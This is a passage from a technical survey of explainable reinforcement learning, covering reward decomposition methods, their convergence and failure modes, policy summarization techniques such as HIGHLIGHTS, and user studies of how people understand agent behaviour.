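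Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues set out the method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). Finale Doshi-Velez was at Harvard University, and the other four authors were at Oregon State University. A year earlier, Erwig, Fern and colleagues, all at Oregon State, had defined early versions of the method's two kinds of explanation in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*. The 2019 paper added a sounder way to learn the separate values, extended one of the definitions, and tried out the explanations in two environments.

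### Three ways to learn the parts

Let $C$ be the set of reward types. The reward is a sum over the types, and so is the Q-value of any policy $\pi$, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Every part must refer to the same policy. $Q_c^{\pi}$ is the expected reward of type $c$ for an agent that pursues the total reward. This may be much less than an agent could get by pursuing type $c$ alone.

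The three learning rules that Juozapaitis and colleagues compare all correct each part after every step:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\right]$$

They differ only in $a'$, the action that the update assumes will come next:

| Rule | Assumed next action $a'$ |
|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | The best action for type $c$ alone |
| drSARSA | The action the agent really takes next, including random exploratory moves |
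| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | The action with the largest total over all types |

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a robot can deliver parcel A for a reward of 5 or parcel B for a reward of 4, and either delivery ends the run. It can also wait for one step, which earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.9, and while learning, the robot picks one of the three actions at random one time in ten. After long training, the rules give these values for waiting:

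| Rule | Parcel A | Parcel B | Total for waiting | Total for delivering A | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 4.5 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 5 | Wait |
| drSARSA | 4.33 | 0.12 | 4.45 | 5 | Deliver A |
| drQ | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | Deliver A |

Under HRA, the value for parcel A assumes that the robot will deliver A next, and the value for parcel B assumes that it will deliver B next. It can't do both, so the total is too high. The robot waits, finds itself in the same position, and waits again forever. In general, adding up separate maxima can only overstate what a single action can achieve:

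$$\sum_c \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a') \;\geq\; \max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call a state like this an attractor. It can arise even when collecting one reward doesn't end the run. In one of their examples, every step towards one of three fruits leads away from the other two, and with a discount factor above 0.5 the agent walks into a wall indefinitely.

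Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) designed HRA in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning, not to explain actions. The value of a single fruit depends on far fewer variables than the value of a whole game, so it can be learned faster. HRA achieved above-human scores in Ms Pac-Man, though its designers acknowledged that the summed values do not generally lead to an optimal policy.

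The drSARSA rule comes from *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003), which studies an agent built from subagents with separate reward functions. In the parcel example, the rule leads to the right choice but a slightly wrong explanation. Parcel B's value is 0.12 because a robot that sometimes acts at random will occasionally deliver B by accident. Engineers usually switch exploration off once training ends, and then the robot never delivers B after waiting. Reducing exploration during training would not solve the problem, because an explanation compares the chosen action with a rejected one, and the agent has to try rejected actions often to learn their values accurately.

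Only drQ gives the correct parts for the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the largest total. If the robot waits, its best next move is to deliver A, so waiting has a value of 4.5 from parcel A and 0 from parcel B.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Juozapaitis and colleagues took the drQ rule from earlier work on teams of agents and proved that it works. Half of the result is easy to see. If $a^+$ is the action with the largest total in the next state, adding the targets for all the types gives

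$$\sum_c \left[r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)\right] = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This is the target in ordinary Q-learning, so the existing proofs for Q-learning also apply to the total. Laroche and colleagues had already proposed a similar update and argued that it reaches the global optimum if every part of the system has access to the full state.

The parts are harder, because the target for each one depends on $a^+$, and $a^+$ can change whenever the estimate for another type changes. The usual proof needs the updates to form a contraction, a mapping that brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and early in learning drQ does not appear to have one. The new proof shows that a contraction does exist after a finite number of updates, and that the correct parts are its fixed point. With probability 1, therefore,

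$$Q_c^{t}(s,a) \to Q_c^{\pi^*}(s,a) \quad \text{for every type, state and action}$$

where $t$ counts the updates and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The conditions are the standard ones for Q-learning. The agent must update every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.

The theorem applies to tables of Q-values and describes the limit of endless training, so it does not bound the error after a million steps. It also does not cover neural networks, where correcting the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others. Juozapaitis and colleagues provide a neural network version, drDQN, but the evidence for its accuracy is experimental.

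Even in a table, ties can make the split depend on which optimal policy is used. If parcels A and B were both worth 5, there would be two optimal policies. Waiting would be worth 4.5 under either, but all of that value would come from parcel A under one policy and from parcel B under the other.

A network trained with any of these rules still chooses an action by adding up its parts, so the parts always show correctly which estimates favoured that action. The theorem concerns whether those estimates accurately predict future rewards. In the parcel example, HRA's values faithfully explain why the robot waits, even though they incorrectly predict the rewards that will follow.

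### From a list of differences to a short explanation

The bottom row of the warehouse table is a reward difference explanation. For actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state $s$, it lists the difference for every type:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive difference is a reason for $a_1$, and a negative one is a reason for $a_2$. The user usually sees the differences as a bar chart.

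With a dozen types, the chart may be too much to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the reasons that settle the comparison. It starts from the total disadvantage of the preferred action:

$$d = \sum_{c\,:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of reasons that outweighs this disadvantage:

$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d$$

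A program can find it by adding positive reasons from the largest down until they exceed $d$. The negative part shows why all of those reasons are needed. Removing the smallest of them leaves

$$v = \sum_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c \;-\; \min_{c \in \text{MSX}^+} \Delta_c$$

and the explanation adds the smallest set of negative reasons that outweighs what is left:

$$\text{MSX}^- = \arg\min_{M \subseteq C} |M| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{c \in M} -\Delta_c > v$$

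Suppose the differences are +7, +4, +2, −8 and −1. The disadvantage is 8 + 1 = 9. The largest positive reason, +7, is not enough to outweigh it, but +7 and +4 together make 11. Dropping the +4 would leave 7, which the −8 outweighs by itself. The explanation therefore consists of +7, +4 and −8, three of the five reasons.

If there are no negative reasons, Juozapaitis and colleagues say both sets are empty, which means the agent expects $a_1$ to be better in every respect. The printed formula doesn't quite give this result, because an empty set sums to 0, which is not greater than a disadvantage of 0. When every reason is needed to settle the comparison, the short explanation is as long as the full list.

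Khan and colleagues had used the name earlier for their template explanations. Their version has to show that the recommended action beats every alternative, even if each omitted reason takes its worst possible value, so it tends to be longer. The newer version compares just two actions and relies on the agent's estimates of the disadvantages, so what it certifies is only as accurate as those estimates.

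Erwig and colleagues measured how much the positive part alone shortens an explanation. Their agent collected eight fruits on a grid while avoiding lightning, which gave nine reward types. In one state, the agent preferred moving right to moving up. The three largest reasons for moving right added up to 0.22, enough to outweigh the four reward types against it, which totalled 0.20. When moving right was compared with moving left, a single fruit worth 0.14 outweighed disadvantages of about 0.12. One reward type was enough for the vast majority of action pairs. The method is probably well suited to games whose rewards come from separate places on a map, since moving towards one fruit often dominates the comparison.

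### CliffWorld

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules in CliffWorld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the exact values. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and earns 10 for a gold bar, 1 for the smaller treasure and 15 for the larger one. The game ends when the agent reaches a treasure, a cliff or a monster. The best policy goes around a range of cliffs to the larger treasure.

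Agents trained with drDQN and with the network version of drSARSA both learned this policy. Their separate values were very close to the correct ones, while the HRA agent's remained far off. The flaw in drSARSA had little visible effect here, although Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that its explanations can be counterintuitive. The result is also weak evidence about deep networks, because each "network" was linear and received only the agent's position, with one input for each cell, which made it equivalent to a table.

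In the cell just below the treasure, the HRA agent should have moved up. Instead it moved right, into a wall, and kept doing so until the game ended. Its total Q-values for the four actions would have shown only that "right" scored higher than "up". The separate values showed that the agent expected about the same treasure reward from every action, but also expected gold from each of the three actions that didn't end the game. It had calculated its gold values as if it would go back for the gold, and its treasure values as if it would take the treasure on the next step. The two-parcel example has the same problem.

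### Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, an agent lands a spacecraft by firing its main engine, its left or right engine, or none of them. The standard version of the game adds up several rewards, which the researchers split into eight types. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. There is one fuel penalty for the main engine and another for the side engines. The other four are shaping rewards, which a designer adds to guide learning before the agent has made its first landing. They depend on the craft's angle, its speed, its distance from the landing pad and whether its legs touch the ground.

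The drDQN and drSARSA agents learned to land safely, but the explanations showed that shaping rewards determined almost all of their choices. In one typical state near the pad, the agent preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. The minimal sufficient explanation for this preference consisted of speed and distance from the pad. The crash penalty and the landing bonus hardly mattered, even though avoiding a crash should have been the main concern at that point.

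Juozapaitis and colleagues show this through examples and do not count how often it happened, but later work supports it. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues trained a different kind of agent on a version of the game and measured each reward type's influence throughout training (*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). Averaged over ten runs, the rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence to the end, which they interpret as a sign that the agent may have relied too much on shaping.

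Mostly pursuing shaping rewards isn't necessarily a fault. These agents landed safely, and some forms of shaping reward leave the best policy unchanged. But an engineer would want to know about it before changing the landing site or the craft, because such an agent may do badly wherever following the shaping rewards doesn't achieve the real goal.

The HRA agent learned to crash, either by flying out of the frame or by toppling over. Its explanations showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the engine in order to avoid the penalties for fuel, speed and instability. They also revealed a training fault: the agent had learned huge positive values for reward types that can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, a widely used algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Early in training, its adaptive step sizes can push such an estimate slightly above zero, and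 later updates amplify the error. The total alone would have given no reason to suspect a fault, since it can be positive.

These cases are good evidence that the method helps specialists find faults, but they don't show whether reward bars help anyone else. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested that on people.

### Who supplies the reward types?

This method works only if someone supplies meaningful reward types. That is often easy, because designers tend to build a reward by adding up separate terms. For instance, the reward for an agent that played the video game Dota 2 combined more than ten measures, such as kills, deaths and net worth.

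But there are infinitely many ways to split a reward, and they lead to different explanations, some less informative than others. If the warehouse designer had put both parcels under "deliveries", the reasons for docking would be +1.6 for deliveries and −1 for the trip. That also adds up to 0.6, but it hides that the robot gave up one parcel for a chance at another.

A program can split the reward if the reward exists as readable code. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) have a language model identify the terms in the code and rewrite it to return each one separately. They then run the trained agent in a simulator and add up each type of reward, so the agent doesn't need retraining. They demonstrated this on four connected water tanks, where the agent controls two pumps to keep the lower tanks at set levels. The explanation showed that the agent first corrected the level in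 one tank and later corrected both together. This is an easy case because the reward has just three terms, and the paper's accuracy tests cover other parts of the system. Like any simulated forecast, the sums may differ from the agent's own estimates.

Other researchers try to learn the reward types from experience. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) points out that most possible splits are uninteresting, so its method looks for nontrivial sub-rewards that an agent can collect independently of one another. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learns hidden reward channels without needing the state to be divided up in advance, and uses them to improve the agent's learning. In the game Seaquest, such channels might correspond to shooting sharks and rescuing divers.

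Learned channels have no names, so a person still has to work out what they mean. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) make this easier in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* by learning a mask for each sub-reward, which shows the parts of the screen that predict it. The training favours masks that contain enough information to predict the reward, cover little of the screen and overlap as little as possible. The masks also address a second weakness of reward decomposition, which shows what an agent expects but not which features of the state led to that expectation.

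In Gopher, a game in which a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling its holes, the masks picked out the farmer and the gopher. A version trained without these constraints highlighted a passing bird. The researchers identified the gopher channel by inspecting it after training. The action chosen from the full screen matched the action chosen from only the parts the masks picked out 84.6% of the time in Gopher and 65.8% in Ms Pac-Man, so in Ms Pac-Man the masks left out something that would have changed about a third of the choices. The method works less well when rewards depend on one another, as they do in Ms Pac-Man, where the player can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill.

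### Agents with a separate policy network

The rules above suit agents that choose from a short list of actions by comparing Q-values. Many robots need continuous actions, such as an exact amount of thrust. They often learn by an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) picks actions and another (the critic) estimates their Q-values. MacGlashan and colleagues give the critic one output for each reward type and train the actor on the weighted sum of these outputs.

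Their first attempt performed worse than the standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, which keeps two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward type made the total too pessimistic, so they instead took every part from whichever critic had the lower total. They also adjusted the training to reduce conflicts between reward types. With both changes, the explainable agents slightly outperformed the standard ones across eight environments.

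With a continuous action there are infinitely many alternatives to compare. MacGlashan and colleagues instead ask how much the next improvement to the action would change if one reward type disappeared. If $w_i$ is the weight of type $i$ in the total and $\lambda$ is a step size, this influence simplifies to

$$I_i = \lambda\,\lVert w_i \nabla_a Q_i(s,a) \rVert$$

which measures how steeply the Q-value for type $i$ changes as the action changes. A type can have a large Q-value and almost no influence, if the agent will receive about the same amount whatever it does.

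They used this to diagnose a two-legged robot that stood still instead of learning to cross obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward. Starting the penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raising it gradually led to significantly more forward progress. In Lunar Lander, the agent's separate prediction of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, because the simulator waits many steps before giving that reward and nothing the agent observes changes in that time. Letting the agent observe how long the craft had been motionless improved the prediction.

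These explanations are less direct for an actor-critic agent than for one that picks the action with the largest total. The critic's estimates guided the actor's training, but the actor picks the action and may not have learned to follow the critic exactly. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the estimates apply only to the current policy, so they don't show what an agent would do if someone changed the weights and retrained it.

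### Splitting the value by time

Even when a reward type is well chosen, its value still combines the size of a reward with its probability. The warehouse robot's 3.6 for the large parcel, like its total, could come from a likely large reward or a certain smaller one.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) separate the rewards by when they arrive, which requires no reward types at all. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, they give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 and 3.52. Split over five steps, they become:

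| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes earn the same number of points, but the drone goes down because it reaches the coins sooner that way. The agent adds up these numbers to choose its action, so the explanation uses the same values as the decision, as it does with reward types. An existing agent needs retraining to produce them. Towers and colleagues retrained agents for three Atari games, and the retrained agents scored close to the originals.

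Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, combine a split by time with a split by event. Their method learns the probability of each event at each future step. If the events cover every possibility without overlapping, and each event $k$ always earns the same reward $r_k$, the Q-value is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \sum_k r_k \, P(\text{event } k \text{ at step } h)$$

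For the warehouse robot, this would separately list the 0.8 chance of a large delivery and the reward of 5. A person still has to choose the events, but "the robot delivers the large parcel" is easier to define and understand than a share of a Q-value.

They tested the method on a simulated taxi that uses fuel and sometimes gets stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finish at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and finish more than ten steps later. The explanations revealed this threshold, which the policy had learned. In another state, the explanations showed that the taxi's preferred route had about a 50% risk of running out of fuel, and that the alternative was about as risky but slower. Neither a single Q-value nor a comparison of the two totals would have shown that risk.

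Ruggeri and colleagues also proved that the predictions converge to the correct values in the tabular case, and they checked them against exact calculations. The average squared errors were at most about 0.0006, but the largest error in a predicted probability was about 0.28 for actions the policy chose and about 0.78 for actions it rejected. A contrastive explanation depends equally on both sets of predictions.

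These predictors are also separate from the policy, because the researchers trained them after the taxi had learned to drive. Like a simulator, they therefore would not show whether a bad choice came from a mistaken expectation.

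## How can a few examples convey a whole policy?

Reward decomposition explains one choice at a time, so a manager deciding whether to leave the warehouse robot alone overnight would have to study many bar charts. Watching recordings of it takes less expertise, but most of a shift is uneventful, and the manager might stop watching before anything revealing happens. A policy summary would show the manager only a few well-chosen moments.

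*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) proposed creating such summaries as a research problem. Most earlier methods explained a decision after the agent had made it. Amir and colleagues wanted to describe what an agent is likely to do before it acts, so that people could choose between agents or decide how much autonomy to give one. This requires a way to choose which states to show, a way to describe them in terms the user knows, and an interface for exploring them.

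They suggested two ways to pick the states. A program can use the agent's estimates, such as its Q-values. Or researchers can ask many people to program an agent for the same task and see which situations those programs treat differently. People presumably consider those situations important. Of the 29 works that Saulières counts as policy summaries, 13 show short sequences of behaviour and 8 show single critical states.

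### The largest gaps between Q-values

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, use the agent's Q-values. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If a car misses a turn in a city, it often makes little difference because the next turn is about as good, so the gap is small. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay, so the gap is large.

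When the warehouse robot's battery is low, docking is worth 2.6 and carrying the small parcel is worth 2, a gap of 0.6. Suppose that with a charged battery it can deliver either the large parcel, worth 5, or the small one, worth 2, a gap of 3. A summary with room for one state would show the robot delivering the large parcel, because a mistake there would lose more value, even though a user is more likely to find the trip to the dock puzzling.

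In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran an agent through 50 simulated games of Ms Pac-Man and kept five important moments. For each, it saved a clip of 40 steps, most of them from before the moment, to give the viewer context. The most important moments in a game may all be alike, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces the old one if the new one is more important.

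Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that had trained for different lengths of time and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and picked the one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a small bonus if they chose the better player. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first five clips of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with five random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, perhaps because the best one took more risks early on.

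The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs of agents. In a second study, with 48 people, it was significant for all three, and the more varied summaries helped further with the hardest pair. People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. For the pair where HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips in the first study, viewers were no more confident with HIGHLIGHTS. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it omits.

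Amir and Amir acknowledge two weaknesses in the importance rule. If a state has twenty actions and one of them is absurd, the gap is large even if the other nineteen are equally good and the agent would never choose the absurd one. The rule also relies on the agent's own Q-values, so if a badly trained agent gives similar values to every action in a dangerous state, the program would leave out the state that a user most needs to see.

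### Choosing examples for a model of the viewer

A viewer can tell which of two agents plays better without being able to predict either one's next move. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, choose examples with prediction in mind. Doshi-Velez and Ofra Amir are the other two authors. They look for the $k$ examples from which a viewer could best rebuild the whole policy:

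$$\max_{T \subseteq D,\; |T| = k} \rho\bigl(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\bigr)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $D$ contains every state paired with the action the agent takes there, and $T$ is the summary. $M$ is a model of how the viewer generalises from examples, and $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy this model rebuilds from the summary. $\rho$ measures how similar $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is to $\pi^*$.

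The best summary depends on the viewer model $M$. Psychologists have evidence that people sometimes explain others' behaviour by inferring their goals, and sometimes act on past experience of similar situations without planning. Lage and colleagues built a viewer model for each of these processes.

The goal-inferring viewer uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would produce it. The model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights $w$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ list the discounted amount of each feature to expect after action $a$. If the agent chooses $a$ over $a'$, the viewer learns that

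$$w^\top\bigl(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,a')\bigr) \geq 0$$

For the warehouse robot with the nearly flat battery, docking leads to one trip and, on average, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 discounted large deliveries. Carrying leads to one small delivery. Seeing the robot dock therefore shows that

$$w_{\text{trip}} + 0.72\, w_{\text{large}} \geq w_{\text{small}}$$

A viewer can conclude that the reward for the large parcel is at least 4.17 if they know the rewards for the trip (−1) and the small parcel (2), how often the dock is free, and how the robot discounts later rewards.

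Each example rules out some weights. The program searches for a few short sequences that together rule out everything the full policy would. These sequences can't identify the exact weights, because doubling every weight leaves the policy unchanged, but any weights that remain produce the right behaviour. If the limit of $k$ examples is too small for this, several kinds of behaviour remain possible, and the viewer model picks the reward function that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the examples.

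The copying viewer uses imitation learning, which predicts actions directly from states and has no concept of reward. The model links every pair of states with a strength $v(s,s')$ that depends on how similar they are. It knows the action for each state in the summary. For any other state, the score of an action is a weighted average of its scores elsewhere:

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_{s' \neq s} v(s,s')\, p(a \mid s')}{\sum_{s' \neq s} v(s,s')}$$

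If the summary shows the robot docking with its battery at 15%, this viewer will expect it to dock at 16% too. The program builds the summary one example at a time, always adding the one that leaves the viewer with the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

### Simulated viewers

Lage and colleagues first tested whether a summary works less well when it is made with the wrong model of the viewer. They made summaries for each of two kinds of viewer, showed every summary to both kinds, and measured how well each viewer rebuilt the policy. They used three tasks. In the gridworld, an agent moves over coloured tiles with rewards from −100 to 100. In a small version of Pac-Man, it tries to reach a food pellet while avoiding a ghost. In a simulator of HIV treatment, it uses six measurements from a patient to decide whether to give each of two drugs.

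The copying viewer predicted more actions correctly in the HIV and Pac-Man tasks, and the goal-inferring viewer did better in the gridworld. Each did best with summaries made for it, except in two cases where a mismatched summary worked about as well. In one of these cases, in the HIV task, the copying viewer got many actions wrong but still rebuilt a policy that earned nearly as much reward as the original. A summary can therefore help a viewer reproduce how well an agent performs without helping it predict the agent's actions accurately.

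### The study with 147 people

Lage and colleagues then recruited 147 people for the HIV and gridworld tasks. Each person saw one summary, either made for copying or made for inferring goals, and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so that nobody could rely on medical knowledge. The table compares people's accuracy with that of the simulated viewers in the same nine states:

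| Task | Summary made for | Copying model | Goal-inferring model | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| HIV | Inferring goals | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Gridworld | Copying | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld | Inferring goals | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In the HIV task, people who saw the summary made for copying got about four of the nine predictions right, compared with three for the others (p < 0.001). When asked how they made their predictions, 78% described copying the action from similar cases, and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. This is good evidence that a summary works better when it suits the way people reason.

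The benefit of matching may be smaller over the whole policy, because Lage and colleagues picked summaries and test states for which the simulations showed a clear advantage. In the nine HIV states, the copying model's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.33 when it got the wrong summary, but over all the states outside the summary, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.76.

In the gridworld, the choice of summary made no significant difference. Of the participants, 27% described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, and 15% described copying. The other answers were too vague to classify. People who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described copying. The goal-inferring people did equally well with either summary, while the goal-inferring model had scored 1.00 with one and 0.22 with the other, so the people were evidently getting something from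 the examples that the model could not.

People did better than chance in both tasks but far worse than a model with a matching summary, partly because they looked at different features from the model. Some thought the gridworld agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the researchers had told them it responded only to tile colours. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the bar charts. A summary that is ideal for a model can therefore not work for a person who compares states differently.

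Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, found more support for the goal-inferring model. She taught 39 people the policies of two simulated robots on grids, using demonstrations, practice tests and feedback. Of the 25 people who had to explain their predictions, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and penalties, and only 2 mostly copied earlier examples. The 15 generally predicted the robots' behavior better than the others. As with Lage and colleagues' gridworld, this doesn't show that reasoning about rewards caused the better predictions, since more careful people may be more likely both to reason that way and to predict well.

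Narayan also showed some participants a wrong route and asked them to correct it. She based the routes on common mistakes from an earlier study, such as underestimating the penalty for driving through mud. Teachers have used this technique successfully in mathematics, but here it had no significant effect on predictions, either immediately or a day later. With only 12 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

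### Starting from what the viewer believes

An example teaches little if the viewer already expects it. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein take this into account in a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a collection of workshop papers. Their program represents the viewer's belief as a sample of reward functions $\tilde{R}_1, \ldots, \tilde{R}_n$ that the viewer considers plausible. For each reward function $R$, the viewer expects the agent to prefer actions with higher Q-values, but not with certainty:

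$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^R(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^R(s,a')}}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means that the viewer expects fewer mistakes. The value of showing action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} P(a \mid s, \tilde{R}_i)}$$

where $R^*$ is the agent's real reward function. Suppose docking has a probability of 0.9 under the real rewards but an average of only 0.3 under the rewards the viewer has in mind. Showing the robot dock then scores 3. If the viewer already gives docking a probability of 0.9, it scores 1. The program plans a sequence of moves with a high total score, and Bayes' rule gives the viewer's new belief after seeing it.

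Choudhury and colleagues tried this on a small grid with three goals worth different amounts. Their demonstrations brought the simulated viewer closer to the correct rewards and policy than the baseline methods did. They have not yet compared the method with other ways of choosing examples for a learner, or tested it on people. The method also assumes that the viewer infers rewards, which almost nobody in the HIV study reported doing. The most surprising example may not be the most useful for someone who copies from similar cases.

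### What the examples leave out

Lage and colleagues describe their summaries as non-causal. A clip of the warehouse robot driving to the dock shows what it does with a low battery, but not why. The robot whose designer rewarded it for parking at the dock would produce identical clips. A viewer who inferred the robot's goals from the clips would find a reward function that fits them, but it might be the wrong one. That mistake would not affect predictions about either robot in the same warehouse, but it would matter if the manager wanted to know what the robots would learn to do after someone removed the reward for large parcels. Amitai, Amir and Avni, whose work on interactive summaries appears below, suggest adding reward bars to the clips to show what the agent expected from each decision.

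Viewers also have to guess what the agent does in the states a summary omits, so they can easily miss a fault. The music recommender plays "The Final Countdown" for one query in ten, but five random examples would miss the song 59% of the time, and a viewer who saw it once would have no reason to think it odd. HIGHLIGHTS would probably not select it either, because the choice of any one song makes little difference. Measuring how much of the policy a viewer can rebuild doesn't solve the problem, since a viewer could predict 91% of an agent's actions and still be wrong about every dangerous one.

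One alternative to clips is text, which can cover many more episodes than anyone would watch. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a large language model to summarise the patterns in an agent's behaviour. Experts found that the summaries captured the main points they had noticed themselves, without inventing anything significant. In a user study, people preferred the text to summaries made of clips and did at least as well at identifying which agent the text described. But a written generalisation can be false, unlike a clip of something the agent did, so a user would still want a way to check it.

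### Letting the viewer ask

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne proposed in 2018 that users should be able to query an agent about situations missing from its summary. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users do this by searching a library of recorded behaviour. An expert first chooses the terms users can use to describe a state. For a simulated car on a motorway, these include its lane and whether it is behind another car. The user then picks a start, an end and a constraint from menus, and the system plays matching clips.

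For example, a user might ask to see the car start in lane 1 behind another car and stay behind a car until it reaches lane 4. The program translates this into a formula in temporal logic, a language for describing how things change over time:

$$\text{lane 1} \land \text{behind} \land X\,(\text{behind}\; U\; \text{lane 4})$$

$X$ means "from the next frame" and $U$ means "until". The program turns the formula into a simple machine that reads a recording frame by frame and signals when it finds a match. It goes through each recording at most twice. The menus for the motorway allow 30,000 different queries.

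Amitai and colleagues first checked whether people without training in logic could use the system. They recruited 40 people to match queries with clips and written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90% of answers were correct. Most mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint.

In a second study, 13 graduate students looked for a hidden fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. The students saw two clips of the fault, suggested what might trigger it, and then checked their ideas. Eight of them could search for clips, and five could watch up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Amitai and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 3:

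| System | Average score before checking | Average score after checking | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The groups are too small for a statistical comparison, and the HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses. The final answer also had to name a single trigger, so anyone who had listed the right one among several was bound to gain or lose a point. The students' behavior is more informative than the averages. Three of the five in the HIGHLIGHTS group had the right trigger in mind and gave it up for a vaguer answer. To test whether the fault depended on both the lane and the other car, they needed to see the car in lane 2 with no car below it, and in another lane with a car below it, but they could not ask for either. The clips they got tended to show the moments before a crash, when the choice of action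 matters most, and did not always include the trigger.

Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that queries may be unnecessary work for someone who only wants a general impression of an agent. They suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS and then using queries to investigate anything suspicious. The user must still think of the right question and express it in the terms that the expert included in the menus.

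The search also covers only recorded behaviour. If a query for crashes in lane 3 returns nothing, the car may be safe there, or it may not yet have met a situation in which it would crash. Engineers often use temporal logic to prove that a system meets a specification in every possible run. Here the formula only selects clips, so an empty result proves nothing about states outside the library.

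## Do these explanations help people understand an agent?

Researchers can test an explanation on the people who will use it, on volunteers with a simpler task, or without any people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave these three levels of evaluation names:

| Level | Who takes part | What it might look like for the warehouse robot |
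|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users with a real task | Engineers use reward bars to find out why the robot blocks an aisle |
| Human-grounded | People with a simplified task | Volunteers predict the robot's next move in a simulation |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program counts how often a surrogate matches the robot |

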